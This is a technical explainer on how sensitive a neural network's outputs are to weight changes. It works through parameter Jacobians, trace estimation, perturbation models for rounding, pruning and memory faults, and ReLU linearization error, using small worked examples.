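# Estimating how sensitive a neural network's outputs are to its weights: first-order models and Hutchinson's trace estimator

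## Weights, outputs and derivatives: the background

Parameter sensitivity is how much a trained neural network's outputs change when its weights change slightly. A neural network is a function f(x; w), where x is the input, such as an image or a passage of text, and w is a list of p numbers called weights. The function combines the input with the weights in many layers of arithmetic and outputs a list of K numbers. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a classifier or a language model, the outputs are usually logits, which are raw scores, one for each class or each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A fixed formula called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

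It is natural to think of w as settled once training ends. In practice it goes on changing, for at least four ordinary reasons.

Quantization rounds weights so that each takes up 8 or 4 bits of memory instead of 16 or 32. If the permitted values are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.25, a change of 0.013. Pruning sets weights to zero so that the computation can skip them, which would change the same weight by −0.237. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, can change every weight at once. Each of these operations turns the weights w into w + δ, where δ, the weight perturbation, is the list of changes to all p weights. *TPV* (Arpit, 2025) treats rounding, pruning and the noise from wrong labels in fine-tuning as small random perturbations with mean zero around a fixed trained model. This suits rounding quite well but pruning less well, because anyone who prunes a weight knows the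 change beforehand.

The remaining reason is faulty memory. High-energy particles or decay in the silicon can flip stored bits and corrupt a program's results without warning, as Huang, Di and Li explain in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026). The harm depends on which bit flips. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit of the weight 0.5 gives about 0.5005, while flipping the top bit of its exponent gives 32,768. Memory hardware usually corrects single flipped bits, but some errors affect several bits at once. *RangeGuard* (2026), a paper on error correction, cites a 54-day training run at Meta on 16,384 processors that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times, an average of once every 18 hours.

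Those errors stopped the job, so they were noticed. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, studied errors that stay in place. They flipped two random bits of one random weight in language models of 27 to 30 billion weights, then ran the damaged models as agents more than 4,300 times. On smart-home tasks, one 27-billion-weight model's accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but its average output grew by half, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Across their benchmarks, 96% of the extra output came from runs in which the model got stuck repeating a single token. A typical fault does little harm but a few do a great deal, so it would help to know in advance which weights matter.

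### Sensitivity of what, and to what

One can always measure the effect of a weight change by running the network before and after it and comparing the outputs. This is exact for the inputs tested, and it is the right method for a single rounding scheme and a modest set of inputs. But using it to decide which of a billion weights to round coarsely takes a lot of computation, and a single comparison doesn't show which weights caused the change in the outputs. Derivatives provide that information, but they are accurate only for small changes in the weights.

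This sensitivity is local: it concerns small changes to the weights of one trained network. Arpit contrasts it with the global variance that comes from retraining the whole network from a different random start, which is a property of the training procedure more than of any particular model.

Output sensitivity also differs from loss sensitivity. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. Suppose a network outputs 10, the correct answer is 10, and the loss is the squared error. A weight change that moves the output to 10.1 raises the loss by only 0.01, because the loss is at its minimum, where its first derivative is zero even though the output's derivative is not. If the outputs are logits, adding 7 to every one is a large change, but it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, along with any loss that depends only on them. Output sensitivity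 can be measured with inputs alone, without labels.

A network's output can change because its input changes or because its weights change. For the one-weight network y = wx with w = 3 and x = 2, the output changes at a rate of 3 per unit of x, which is the value of the weight, and at a rate of 2 per unit of w, which is the value of the input. In larger networks, these rates become matrices called the input Jacobian and the parameter Jacobian. *DSP-Reg* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts both into one equation, in which the output change is approximately the input Jacobian times the input change plus the parameter Jacobian times the weight change. Research on adversarial images, where an attacker alters a few pixels, mostly concerns the input Jacobian. Rounding, pruning, fine-tuning and memory faults change the weights, so they concern the parameter Jacobian.

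### The parameter Jacobian and its size

Take a toy function with three weights, two outputs and one fixed input:

y₁ = w₁w₂ and y₂ = w₂ + 3w₃, at w = (2, 5, 1).

The *gradient* of a single number with respect to the weights is the list of its derivatives, one per weight. The gradient of y₁ is (w₂, w₁, 0) = (5, 2, 0).

The *parameter Jacobian* J stacks the gradients of all the outputs as rows, so it has K rows and p columns. For the toy function, the rows are (5, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Each column contains the rates at which the outputs respond to one weight. The middle column, (2, 1), means that raising w₂ by 0.01 raises y₁ by 0.02 and y₂ by 0.01. The gradient is a Jacobian with one row.

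The *squared Frobenius norm* of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. For J this is 25 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 9 = 39. The norm is a crude but useful single measure of how strongly the outputs respond overall to changes in the weights.

The *trace* of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so the matrix with rows (29, 2) and (2, 10) has trace 39. The agreement with the previous figure is no accident, because that matrix is JJᵀ (Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged). Each diagonal entry of JJᵀ is the sum of squares along one row of J. Each diagonal entry of the larger matrix JᵀJ is the sum of squares down one column, here 25, 5 and 9, which again add up to 39. Hence

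tr(JᵀJ) = tr(JJᵀ) = the squared Frobenius norm of J.

The diagonal of JᵀJ splits the total among the individual weights, and the trace is what remains after adding the shares together.

In practice, two products with J matter more than J itself. A *Jacobian-vector product* (JVP) is J times a list of weight changes. With v = (1, 0, −1), the toy function gives Jv = (5, −3). *You Only Linearize Once* (2022) describes a JVP as showing how a function's result changes after a small nudge in a chosen direction. Papers on differentiation usually call the thing being nudged the "input", which here means the weights. A *vector-Jacobian product* (VJP) is Jᵀ times a list u with one entry per output, so it goes from outputs back to weights. With u = (1, 1), it gives (5, 3, 3), the gradient of y₁ + y₂.

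### Forward mode and reverse mode

The simplest way to find a derivative on a computer is to nudge one weight by a small step h, rerun the function, and divide the change in its output by h. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, describe two defects in this method. It needs a separate run for every weight, and h is hard to choose. A large step gives the slope of a chord instead of a tangent, while a small one requires subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error.

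Automatic differentiation avoids both the step and its error. Any numerical program is a chain of additions, multiplications and other elementary operations with known derivatives. The software applies the chain rule to each operation as the program runs. It works with numbers rather than algebraic formulas, and the results are accurate to machine precision.

*Forward mode* computes a JVP by tracking the value of every quantity in the program together with its rate of change along the chosen direction. For v = (1, 0, −1), the weights start as the (value, rate) pairs (2, 1), (5, 0) and (1, −1). The product rule gives y₁ a rate of 1 × 5 + 2 × 0 = 5, and the rate of y₂ is 0 + 3 × (−1) = −3. A single run of the program computes both the values and the rates.

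*Reverse mode* computes a VJP. The program first runs normally and records its intermediate values, then works backwards from the outputs, starting with the numbers in u. For u = (1, 1), the product w₁w₂ passes 5 back to w₁ and 2 back to w₂, while the sum w₂ + 3w₃ passes 1 to w₂ and 3 to w₃. Adding the contributions to each weight gives (5, 3, 3). Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains nearly all neural networks, is reverse mode with a single output, the loss; the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) presents it this way.

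A forward-mode run gives one column of J when v has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, and a reverse-mode run gives one row when u has the same form. Building the whole matrix takes p forward-mode runs or K reverse-mode runs. A network has far more weights than outputs, so building J by rows takes less computation.

Published figures differ on how much computation one run of forward or reverse mode takes. In *Gradients without Backpropagation*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022) give typical running times of 1 to 3 times a plain evaluation for forward mode and 5 to 10 times for reverse mode, and warn that both depend heavily on the program. Grosse's lecture slides, *Taylor Approximations* (2022), give 1 to 2 times for either mode. The documentation of JAX, a Python library for automatic differentiation, gives about three times the arithmetic for either, including the evaluation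 itself. These figures partly measure different things, since some are for time and others for operations, and not all include the original evaluation. For large language models, one can count the operations directly because matrix multiplications dominate. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, a forward pass takes about 2 operations per weight per token. The backward pass takes another 4, because each weight matrix enters two multiplications, one for the derivatives of the weights and one for the derivatives of the layer's inputs. The total of 6 is three times the forward pass alone, which matches the figure in JAX's documentation.

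The two modes differ more in memory use. Forward mode can discard each intermediate value as soon as the next operation has used it. Reverse mode has to keep these values for the backward sweep. In the toy function, for example, the sweep through w₁w₂ needs the stored 2 and 5. How To Scale Your Model calculates that storing the intermediate values for a 64-layer model of width 8,192 takes 84 terabytes on a training batch of 4 million tokens, or about 21 megabytes per token. Software usually stores a fraction of the values and recomputes the rest.

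### Why the Jacobian stays unbuilt

Consider a language model with p = 10⁹ weights, small by current standards, and K = 10⁵ logits for the next token. For one input, J has 10⁵ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁴ entries. At 4 bytes per entry:

| Object | Entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| The weights w | 10⁹ | 4 gigabytes |
| Result of one JVP | 10⁵ | 0.4 megabytes |
| Result of one VJP | 10⁹ | 4 gigabytes |
| JJᵀ, one input | 10¹⁰ | 40 gigabytes |
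| J, one input | 10¹⁴ | 400 terabytes |
| JᵀJ | 10¹⁸ | 4 million terabytes |

A 400-terabyte Jacobian would fill the memory of 5,000 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and every input needs its own Jacobian. JJᵀ would fit on one of these processors, but its entries would still have to be computed.

Computing the exact trace does not require storing all of J. One can compute a row, add its squared entries to a running total, and discard it before computing the next. But this takes 10⁵ backward passes per input. On a text of 1,000 tokens, one backward pass through this model takes about 4 × 10⁹ × 10³ = 4 × 10¹² operations, so the exact trace takes about 4 × 10¹⁷, and averaging it over a thousand texts takes 4 × 10²⁰. That is about three times the computation needed to train the same model on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations at 6 per weight per token. Working column by column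 would take far more, because it requires a billion forward-mode runs for each text.

A single JVP or VJP, by contrast, takes about as much compute as one training step on the same text, and the standard method needs only a modest number of them. The method uses the first-order model, which predicts the output change as Jδ. Under this model, the average squared change is the trace of a matrix made from J, which the method estimates from the products of J with random vectors. Hazelden (2025), in *Fast Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment, Norm and Effective Rank via Trace Estimation*, points out that JVPs or VJPs alone are enough to estimate the trace of JJᵀ, so a library that offers only backpropagation is sufficient.

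## Predicting the output change with a first-order model

For a small weight perturbation δ, the first-order model predicts

f(x; w + δ) ≈ f(x; w) + Jδ.

Here J is the parameter Jacobian at the trained weights, so Jδ is a single Jacobian-vector product. The formula leaves out terms that multiply two or more weight changes together. The gap between the true output change and Jδ is the linearization error. In a smooth network, halving δ halves the predicted output change and cuts the largest omitted term to about a quarter.

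A network with one input, two hidden units and two outputs will serve as the running example:

h₁ = ReLU(w₁x) and h₂ = ReLU(w₂x), with x = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.1

y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = 2h₁ − h₂

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here both units receive positive numbers, so h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0.1 and the outputs are (1.1, 1.9). Raising w₁ by a small amount raises y₁ by the same amount and y₂ by twice as much. Raising w₂ by a small amount raises y₁ and lowers y₂ by that amount. The rows of J are therefore (1, 1) and (2, −1). Summing the squared entries in each column of J gives a sensitivity of 5 for w₁ and 2 for w₂, so the trace of JᵀJ is 7.

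For δ = (0.05, −0.02), the model predicts an output change of Jδ = (0.03, 0.12). Running the network at the new weights (1.05, 0.08) gives (1.13, 2.02), a change of exactly (0.03, 0.12). The prediction stays exact until one of the weights falls below zero and the activation function switches off its unit.

### From one change to an average

When δ comes from noise or memory faults, we don't know it beforehand. We can still estimate the average squared length of the output change, E‖Jδ‖², where E is the average over all possible perturbations.

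| Expression | Reason |
|---|---|
| E‖Jδ‖² = E[δᵀJᵀJδ] | The squared length of a vector v is vᵀv |
| = E[tr(δᵀJᵀJδ)] | A single number is a 1 × 1 matrix, equal to its own trace |
| = E[tr(JᵀJδδᵀ)] | tr(AB) = tr(BA), so δᵀ can move from the front to the back |
| = tr(JᵀJ E[δδᵀ]) | The trace is a sum, so averaging can go inside it, and J doesn't depend on δ |
| = tr(JᵀJ C) | C is the perturbation matrix, the average of δδᵀ |

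All of this is for one input. Averaging over inputs replaces JᵀJ by its average, the sensitivity matrix G, and the prediction becomes

expected squared output change ≈ tr(GC).

The last step requires that the weight changes don't depend on the input. The derivation doesn't require Gaussian noise or independence between weights. Arpit derives the formula for a single output and extends it to several, using the notation H_eff for G.

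In the example, if δ₁ and δ₂ are independent with mean zero and variance σ², then (δ₁ + δ₂)² averages 2σ² and (2δ₁ − δ₂)² averages 5σ². Their sum averages 7σ², which equals the trace times the variance, as expected.

The formula puts everything about the trained model into G and everything about the source of the change into C. One measurement of the model can then serve many questions. Suppose someone has the trace of G and wants to compare 8-bit with 4-bit rounding over the same range of weights. The 8-bit grid has 255 steps and the 4-bit grid 15, so the 4-bit steps are 17 times as wide. The predicted squared change is 17² = 289 times as large, and the comparison takes no further runs of the network. (At 4 bits the linear model may well have stopped being accurate, but that is a separate problem.)

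The formula still holds when the weight changes come from training, but its two factors are less cleanly separated because C then depends on the network's own Jacobian. Suppose the training outputs change by only 0.1 per unit of movement along some direction in weight space. Fitting a label error of 0.01 along that direction takes a movement of 0.1. If training makes the smallest weight change that fits the errors as well as possible, noisy labels move the weights furthest along the directions that least affect the training outputs. For a linearized model, Arpit shows that the weight change along a direction with response rate s has variance σ²/s², where σ² is now the variance of the label errors.

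### When the changes don't average to zero

Write the perturbation as δ = μ + ε, where μ is the mean change and ε is noise around it. Then

‖Jδ‖² = ‖Jμ‖² + 2(Jμ)ᵀ(Jε) + ‖Jε‖².

The middle term averages to zero because ε does, so a non-zero mean adds ‖Jμ‖², averaged over inputs, to the noise term. Here C is the average of δδᵀ, so tr(GC) already includes this added term. If C were instead the covariance of the changes, which leaves out their mean, we would have to add the term separately. Arpit assumes a mean of zero, so the two definitions agree there.

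In the example, noise with standard deviation 0.01 gives a predicted squared change of 0.0007. A steady shift of μ = (0.01, −0.01) adds 0.0009, while a shift of (0.01, 0.01) adds only 0.0005 because the effects of its two components on y₂ partly cancel.

In a large network, shifting every weight in the same direction can change an output much more than independent noise of the same size. If an output has a derivative of 0.001 with respect to each of a million weights, independent noise of size 0.001 in every weight moves the output by about 0.001, because most of the contributions cancel. Increasing every weight by 0.001 moves the output by 1. Real derivatives have mixed signs, so a uniform shift would usually change the output less than this, but a small bias in the weight changes can still matter more than much larger noise.

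Analog hardware may have such a bias. It stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a small device and multiplies by passing current through it. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) lists three sources of error in this hardware: imprecise programming of the conductances, noise that varies between runs, and drift over time. Programming errors and run-to-run noise may average out across devices, but drift won't if most of the conductances shift in the same direction.

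### The perturbation matrix for each source

The simplest choice is equal, independent noise in every weight, with C = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The prediction is then σ² tr(G). This is a convenient benchmark, but it doesn't describe every source of noise. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves jitter in the weights because each step uses a random batch of examples. In *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024) found that the size of this jitter generally depends on direction, even in networks of one or two layers with no activation functions. In two-layer networks, the coupling between the layers is itself a source of this unevenness.

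Rounding to a grid with step s moves a weight by at most s/2. If weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between grid points, the rounding error is uniform from −s/2 to s/2, with mean zero and variance s²/12. If we also treat the errors as independent, their covariance matrix is C = (s²/12)I. For the example network, the prediction is 7s²/12.

The formula describes typical weights, but rounding one particular network involves no randomness. With s = 0.05, both example weights already lie on the grid, so the outputs don't change, though the formula predicts a squared change of 0.0015. With s = 0.3, the weights 1 and 0.1 become 0.9 and 0, and the outputs change by (−0.2, −0.1). The squared change is 0.05, which is close to the predicted 0.0525 only by luck. The random model is more reliable with millions of weights, as long as the grid is fine compared with their spread. Anyone who already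 has the rounded weights can skip C and compute Jδ directly.

Some noise grows with the size of the weight. If each weight changes by a random fraction of itself with standard deviation τ, then C is diagonal with entries τ²wⱼ², and the predicted output change is τ² times the sum of wⱼ²Gⱼⱼ, where Gⱼⱼ is the sensitivity of weight j. Rounding in floating-point formats behaves roughly like this because they keep a fixed number of significant digits. Analog devices behave similarly. In *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025), the standard deviation of the measured programming noise is a linear function of the target conductance. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses Gaussian noise that depends on both the weight and the largest weight in the same column of the memory array. C can still be diagonal despite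 this dependence on another weight.

Removing a group of weights, such as one channel of an image network, gives a known δ, equal to −w_g on the group and zero elsewhere. Hence C = w_g w_gᵀ on the group, and the prediction is the average of ‖J_g w_g‖², where J_g contains the group's columns of J. Arpit reaches the same form by changing all the group's weights by the same small fraction σ of themselves, with a random common sign, which makes the mean zero and gives C = σ²w_g w_gᵀ. The result is used to rank groups for pruning.

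Unlike the other forms, group removal uses the off-diagonal entries of G. Setting both example weights to zero changes the outputs by (−1.1, −1.9), a squared change of 4.82. Adding the squared changes from removing each weight separately gives 5.02. The 0.2 difference comes from the off-diagonal entries of −1 in JᵀJ, which has rows (5, −1) and (−1, 2). The two weights partly offset each other in y₂.

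| Source | C | Predicted squared change | Example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal independent noise | σ²I | σ² tr(G) | 7σ² |
| Rounding with step s | (s²/12)I | (s²/12) tr(G) | 0.58s² |
| Noise proportional to the weight | diagonal, τ²wⱼ² | τ² × sum of wⱼ²Gⱼⱼ | 5.02τ² |
| Removal of a group | w_g w_gᵀ | average of ‖J_g w_g‖² | 4.82 (both weights) |

### Dividing the total among layers and weights

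When the changes to different weights are independent with mean zero, every off-diagonal entry of C is zero, and the off-diagonal entries of G drop out of the trace. What remains is

tr(GC) = σ₁²G₁₁ + σ₂²G₂₂ + … + σₚ²Gₚₚ,

where σⱼ² is the variance of the change to weight j. Each weight contributes its own variance times its own sensitivity. If all the weights in a layer have the same variance, the layer contributes that variance times the sum of its sensitivities, and the layers' contributions add up to the total.

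For the example network the sum is 5σ₁² + 2σ₂². Adding one bit to w₁ halves its rounding step, which cuts its variance to a quarter and lowers the total from 7 to 3.25, in units of the original variance. Adding the bit to w₂ instead lowers the total only to 5.5.

The split requires independent noise. Two weights in consecutive layers can interact strongly in the function and still contribute separately, because the first-order model ignores products of their changes. If the noise is correlated within layers but independent between them, the total still splits by layer, but each layer's contribution depends on its whole block of G.

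### The same function with a different trace

Any measure based on raw derivatives depends on how a network's weights are scaled across layers, even when the scaling doesn't affect the outputs. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed this for ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Since ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for positive α, multiplying the weights entering a hidden layer by α and dividing those leaving it by α doesn't change the function. However, the derivatives with respect to the incoming weights shrink by a factor of α, and those with respect to the outgoing weights grow by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues were challenging the idea that networks generalize well when their loss is flat around the trained weights. They proved that rescaling can make the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, arbitrarily large. The same argument applies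 to the trace of G.

To try it on the example, count the four outgoing coefficients (1 and 2 from h₁, 1 and −1 from h₂) as weights too. Each has a derivative equal to the value of its hidden unit, so together they add 1 + 1 + 0.01 + 0.01, and the trace rises from 7 to 9.02. Now multiply w₂ by α and divide the two coefficients of h₂ by α:

| α | w₂ | Coefficients of h₂ | Raw trace | Sum of wⱼ²Gⱼⱼ |
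|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1, −1 | 9.02 | 10.04 |
| 3.16 | 0.316 | 0.316, −0.316 | 7.40 | 10.04 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1, −0.1 | 9.02 | 10.04 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.01, −0.01 | 207 | 10.04 |

All four rows compute the same outputs for every input.

The derivative with respect to a single weight can also be a poor measure of how much the output depends on that weight. In a product such as y = w₁w₂ with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.1, the derivative with respect to each weight is the other weight. The derivative is therefore 2 for the small weight and 0.1 for the large one, although setting either to zero makes the output zero. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) shows a similar effect for whole layers, where the sharpness of the loss (its greatest curvature) can be arbitrarily high if one layer's weight matrix is small enough.

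Much of this goes away if C is tied to the size of the weights. In the last column of the table, each factor of α in a derivative cancels the factor in its weight, so the sum stays at 10.04. In the product, weight times derivative is 0.2 for both factors. This relative sensitivity describes what happens if every weight changes by, say, 1%.

Researchers studying the sharpness of the loss made the same fix. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even under the worst small perturbation. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) notes that SAM uses a single radius for all weights, which makes its measure of sharpness depend on the weights' scale. *ASAM* (2021) divides each weight's change by the weight's size before applying the limit, so larger weights can move further. Another fix measures the size of a weight change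 by how much it changes the network's predicted probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that sharpness measured this way is the same for every rescaled copy of a network.

The raw trace is sometimes the right measure. Rescaled copies of a network compute the same function, but they respond differently to a fixed amount of noise. If a rounding grid has a fixed step, the copy with α = 3.16 has a predicted squared error 18% lower than the original. Arpit makes a similar argument in response to Dinh and colleagues, noting that training noise and finite precision keep real weights from sitting exactly at the minimum.

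*Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) uses the scaling property of ReLU to even out weight ranges before rounding. *A Data and Compute Efficient Design for Limited-Resources Deep Learning* (2020), which adopts the method, describes it as equalizing the ranges of the channels in a layer so that each keeps as much precision as possible. Equalization helps when channels share a rounding step. If each layer has its own step, set by its largest weight, multiplying a whole layer by α also multiplies its step by α, so the rescaling has no benefit.

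So the choice between raw and relative sensitivity depends on the source of the change, which C describes. Relative sensitivity gives no importance to a weight of exactly zero, even though a memory fault can make that weight large.

Experiments on real networks also show the limits of the product example. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, sorted the weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier, by absolute size and changed one tenth of them at a time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, adding the same constant to the largest tenth reduced accuracy by 45.18 percentage points, compared with 1.27 for the smallest tenth and 6.33 for a random tenth. Proportional changes widened the gap, reducing accuracy by 74.38 points for the largest tenth and 1.80 for the smallest. The product example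 alone would lead us to expect the largest effect from a fixed change to the smallest weights, but it compares weights along a single path, while a real network adds up a great many paths.

These figures don't measure the diagonal of G, because adding a constant to a tenth of the weights is a change with a non-zero mean, so the derivatives within the group can reinforce or cancel one another. Chen and colleagues also chose the smallest constant that visibly hurt accuracy when applied to the largest tenth, and they report no variance estimates. Another of their tests, on Mini-ImageNet, gave a different result. Subtracting a constant from the largest tenth lowered accuracy by 15.69 points, while doing the same to each of three tenths of much smaller weights lowered it by 21.37. The three identical drops suggest that accuracy had hit a floor, but the results still make weight size at best a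 rough guide to sensitivity.

### The average direction and the worst one

The trace of G can be modest even when one direction is very damaging. The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the average squared output change per unit of squared movement along its eigenvector. The trace is the sum of these eigenvalues. A perturbation of length r in a random direction gives an average squared output change of r² tr(G)/p, where p is the number of weights. A perturbation of the same length along the top eigenvector gives r² times the largest eigenvalue. In the running example, the eigenvalues are about 5.3 and 1.7, so the largest is only about 1.5 times the average of 3.5.

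With many weights, the output change can be much larger in the worst direction than in a random one. For a single input, J has one row per output, and any δ perpendicular to all the rows gives Jδ = 0. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a blog post on the geometry of trained networks, shows that movement in such directions changes the outputs only at second order. If a network has ten million weights and ten outputs, then for that input the outputs respond at first order to at most ten perpendicular directions. These account for the whole trace, so the worst direction accounts for at least a tenth of it, while a random direction accounts for one ten-millionth on average. The squared change is therefore at least a million times larger in the worst direction, and the change itself at least a thousand times larger. Averaging over many inputs adds more sensitive directions, which lowers these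 guaranteed ratios.

Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, compared random and chosen weight perturbations on VGG-11, an image classifier with 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They wrote the squared output change as δᵀJᵀJδ and computed the eigenvalues of JᵀJ averaged over training examples. Fewer than one direction in 10,000 had an eigenvalue above 0.001, their threshold for a vulnerable direction. Random perturbations of length 1 left accuracy between 88% and 91%. A perturbation of length at most 1, chosen to lie along vulnerable directions, cut accuracy to 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The damaged network labelled most images as automobiles. On a smaller network for handwritten digits, 1,000 random perturbations reduced accuracy from 98% to between 97.2% and 97.6%, while a chosen one reduced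 it to 70%.

The experiment measured accuracy, which tr(GC) doesn't predict, and used networks that were small by 2020 standards. It still shows that a first-order calculation can find directions that random testing would practically never hit. On average, random noise puts only a fraction 1/p of its squared length along any given direction, so the trace is still the right average for independent noise even when one direction is very damaging. A single draw can be far from that average. With Gaussian noise in the running example, the squared change has mean 7σ² and standard deviation 7.9σ². For pruning or steady drift, one should put the known change into C. If an attacker picks the direction, an average is of little use, and the largest eigenvalue is a better measure.

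In later work, SAM's inner step looks for the weight perturbation within a given distance that increases the loss most. Under a first-order approximation, this worst-case perturbation is the gradient of the loss scaled to that distance, as *Monge SAM* (2025) explains. The worst case is also related to the average case. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Möllenhoff and Khan that derives SAM's objective as a relaxation of training with random weight noise.

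*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) addresses the inverse problem of finding the smallest weight change that alters a classifier's decision, and gives exact formulas for simple networks. In the running example, y₂ exceeds y₁ by 0.8, and the gradient of y₂ − y₁ with respect to (w₁, w₂) is (1, −2), which has length √5. The smallest change that makes the outputs equal has length 0.8/√5, about 0.36. It moves the weights to (0.84, 0.42), where both outputs are 1.26.

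## How activation functions complicate the estimate

In the running example, the first-order prediction was exact until a weight fell below zero and its unit switched off. The activation functions' slopes at the trained weights affect the estimate because they are factors in the parameter Jacobian. These slopes also change as the weights move, which is a major source of linearization error.

### The Jacobian of one layer

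In a network of L dense layers, every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Layer l multiplies those outputs, h_{l−1}, by a weight matrix W_l to give z_l, then applies an activation function φ to each entry, so h_l = φ(z_l). The network's input x is h₀. The last layer has no activation function, so the network's outputs are W_L h_{L−1}.

Now raise one weight in layer l, the one from unit j to unit i, by a small amount ε. Entry i of z_l rises by ε times entry j of h_{l−1}. The activation function multiplies this change by its slope at that point, the next weight matrix spreads it over the next layer's units, their activation functions multiply it by their own slopes, and so on up to the outputs. If D_l is the diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(z_l), everything after the first step amounts to multiplication by the backward factor

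B_l = W_L D_{L−1} … W_{l+1} D_l.

It has one row per output and one column per unit of layer l. For the last layer it is the identity matrix.

Each entry in this layer's part of J is therefore one entry of B_l times one entry of h_{l−1}. Every entry of B_l meets every entry of h_{l−1} exactly once, so the sum of squares factorizes:

squared norm of J for layer l = ‖B_l‖² × ‖h_{l−1}‖²,

where ‖B_l‖² is the squared Frobenius norm. A layer is sensitive if it receives large inputs or if the later layers amplify its outputs.

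In the running example both hidden units are on, so D₁ is the identity and B₁ is the matrix of outgoing coefficients, with rows (1, 1) and (2, −1). The squared norm of B₁ is 7 and the input is 1, which gives the trace of 7 found earlier. For the outgoing coefficients, the backward factor is the 2 × 2 identity, with squared norm 2, and the layer's input (1, 0.1) has squared length 1.01. Multiplying these gives 2.02, which brings the total to the earlier 9.02. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives the same formula for two-layer networks with one output. In that case, the derivative for a hidden unit's weights is its outgoing weight times its activation slope times the input.

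The product form requires each weight to act only once per input. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, applies the same weight matrix at every token position. Changing one weight then changes the outputs through all the positions together, and the contributions add up before anything gets squared. With B_t and h_t for position t, the squared norm becomes

sum over all pairs (s, t) of ⟨B_s, B_t⟩ × ⟨h_s, h_t⟩,

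where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The pairs with s = t give the old product form, and the rest can have either sign. Suppose a single weight w acts at two positions with inputs of 1. If the output is wx₁ + wx₂, the derivative is 2 and its square is 4, while the per-position products add up to only 2. If the output is wx₁ − wx₂, the derivative is 0 and the products still add up to 2. With a thousand positions that all push the same way, the product form would be too small by a factor of a thousand. Automatic differentiation adds the positions before squaring, so a JVP or VJP through the whole network avoids the problem.

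### ReLU switches units on and off

The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. While every unit's input stays on the same side of zero, the slopes don't change, so the activation functions cause no error. Once a unit's input crosses zero, the error in the predicted output of that unit equals the distance its input has moved past zero.

In the running example, lowering w₂ by 0.3 takes it from 0.1 to −0.2. The first-order model predicts that h₂ will fall by 0.3, but it falls by only 0.1, because it stops at zero. The predicted squared output change is 0.18 and the true one is 0.02, a ninefold overestimate.

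The estimate's error is smaller for random noise, because only some draws cross zero. If both weights receive independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1, w₂ falls below zero with probability 16%. Cutting off the noise in h₂ at −0.1 reduces its mean square from σ² to 0.758σ². The true expected squared output change is therefore 5σ² + 2 × 0.758σ² ≈ 6.52σ², compared with the predicted 7σ².

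| σ | Chance that h₂ switches off | Predicted squared change | True squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.04% | 7σ² | 7.00σ² |
| 0.05 | 2.3% | 7σ² | 6.92σ² |
| 0.1 | 16% | 7σ² | 6.52σ² |
| 0.3 | 37% | 7σ² | 6.09σ² |

The opposite error occurs when a unit starts out off. With w₂ = −0.1, the columns of J for w₂ and for the two outgoing coefficients of h₂ are zero, so the predicted sensitivity of all three weights is zero. But raising w₂ by 0.3 switches the unit on and changes the outputs by (0.2, −0.2). With noise of σ = 0.1, the true expected squared change is 5.15σ², while the prediction is 5σ².

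The two errors cancel only partly in a network with many units on either side of zero. For a pair of units at 0.1 and −0.1, the average squared change per unit is 0.42σ², while the prediction is 0.50σ². Averaging over inputs also helps, because a unit that is off for one photograph may be on for the next, so its weights usually have some sensitivity in G. The weights of a unit that is off for every input in the sample still have no sensitivity in G.

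In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) attribute the difficulty to how a weight in a ReLU network affects both the slope of the output within a region of inputs and where that region ends. Their example network has one input, x, and three hidden units. Raising the weight between x and the third unit from 1 to 2 makes the output steeper where that unit is on. It also moves the point where the unit switches on from x = 1 to x = 0.5, but the Jacobian describes only the change in steepness.

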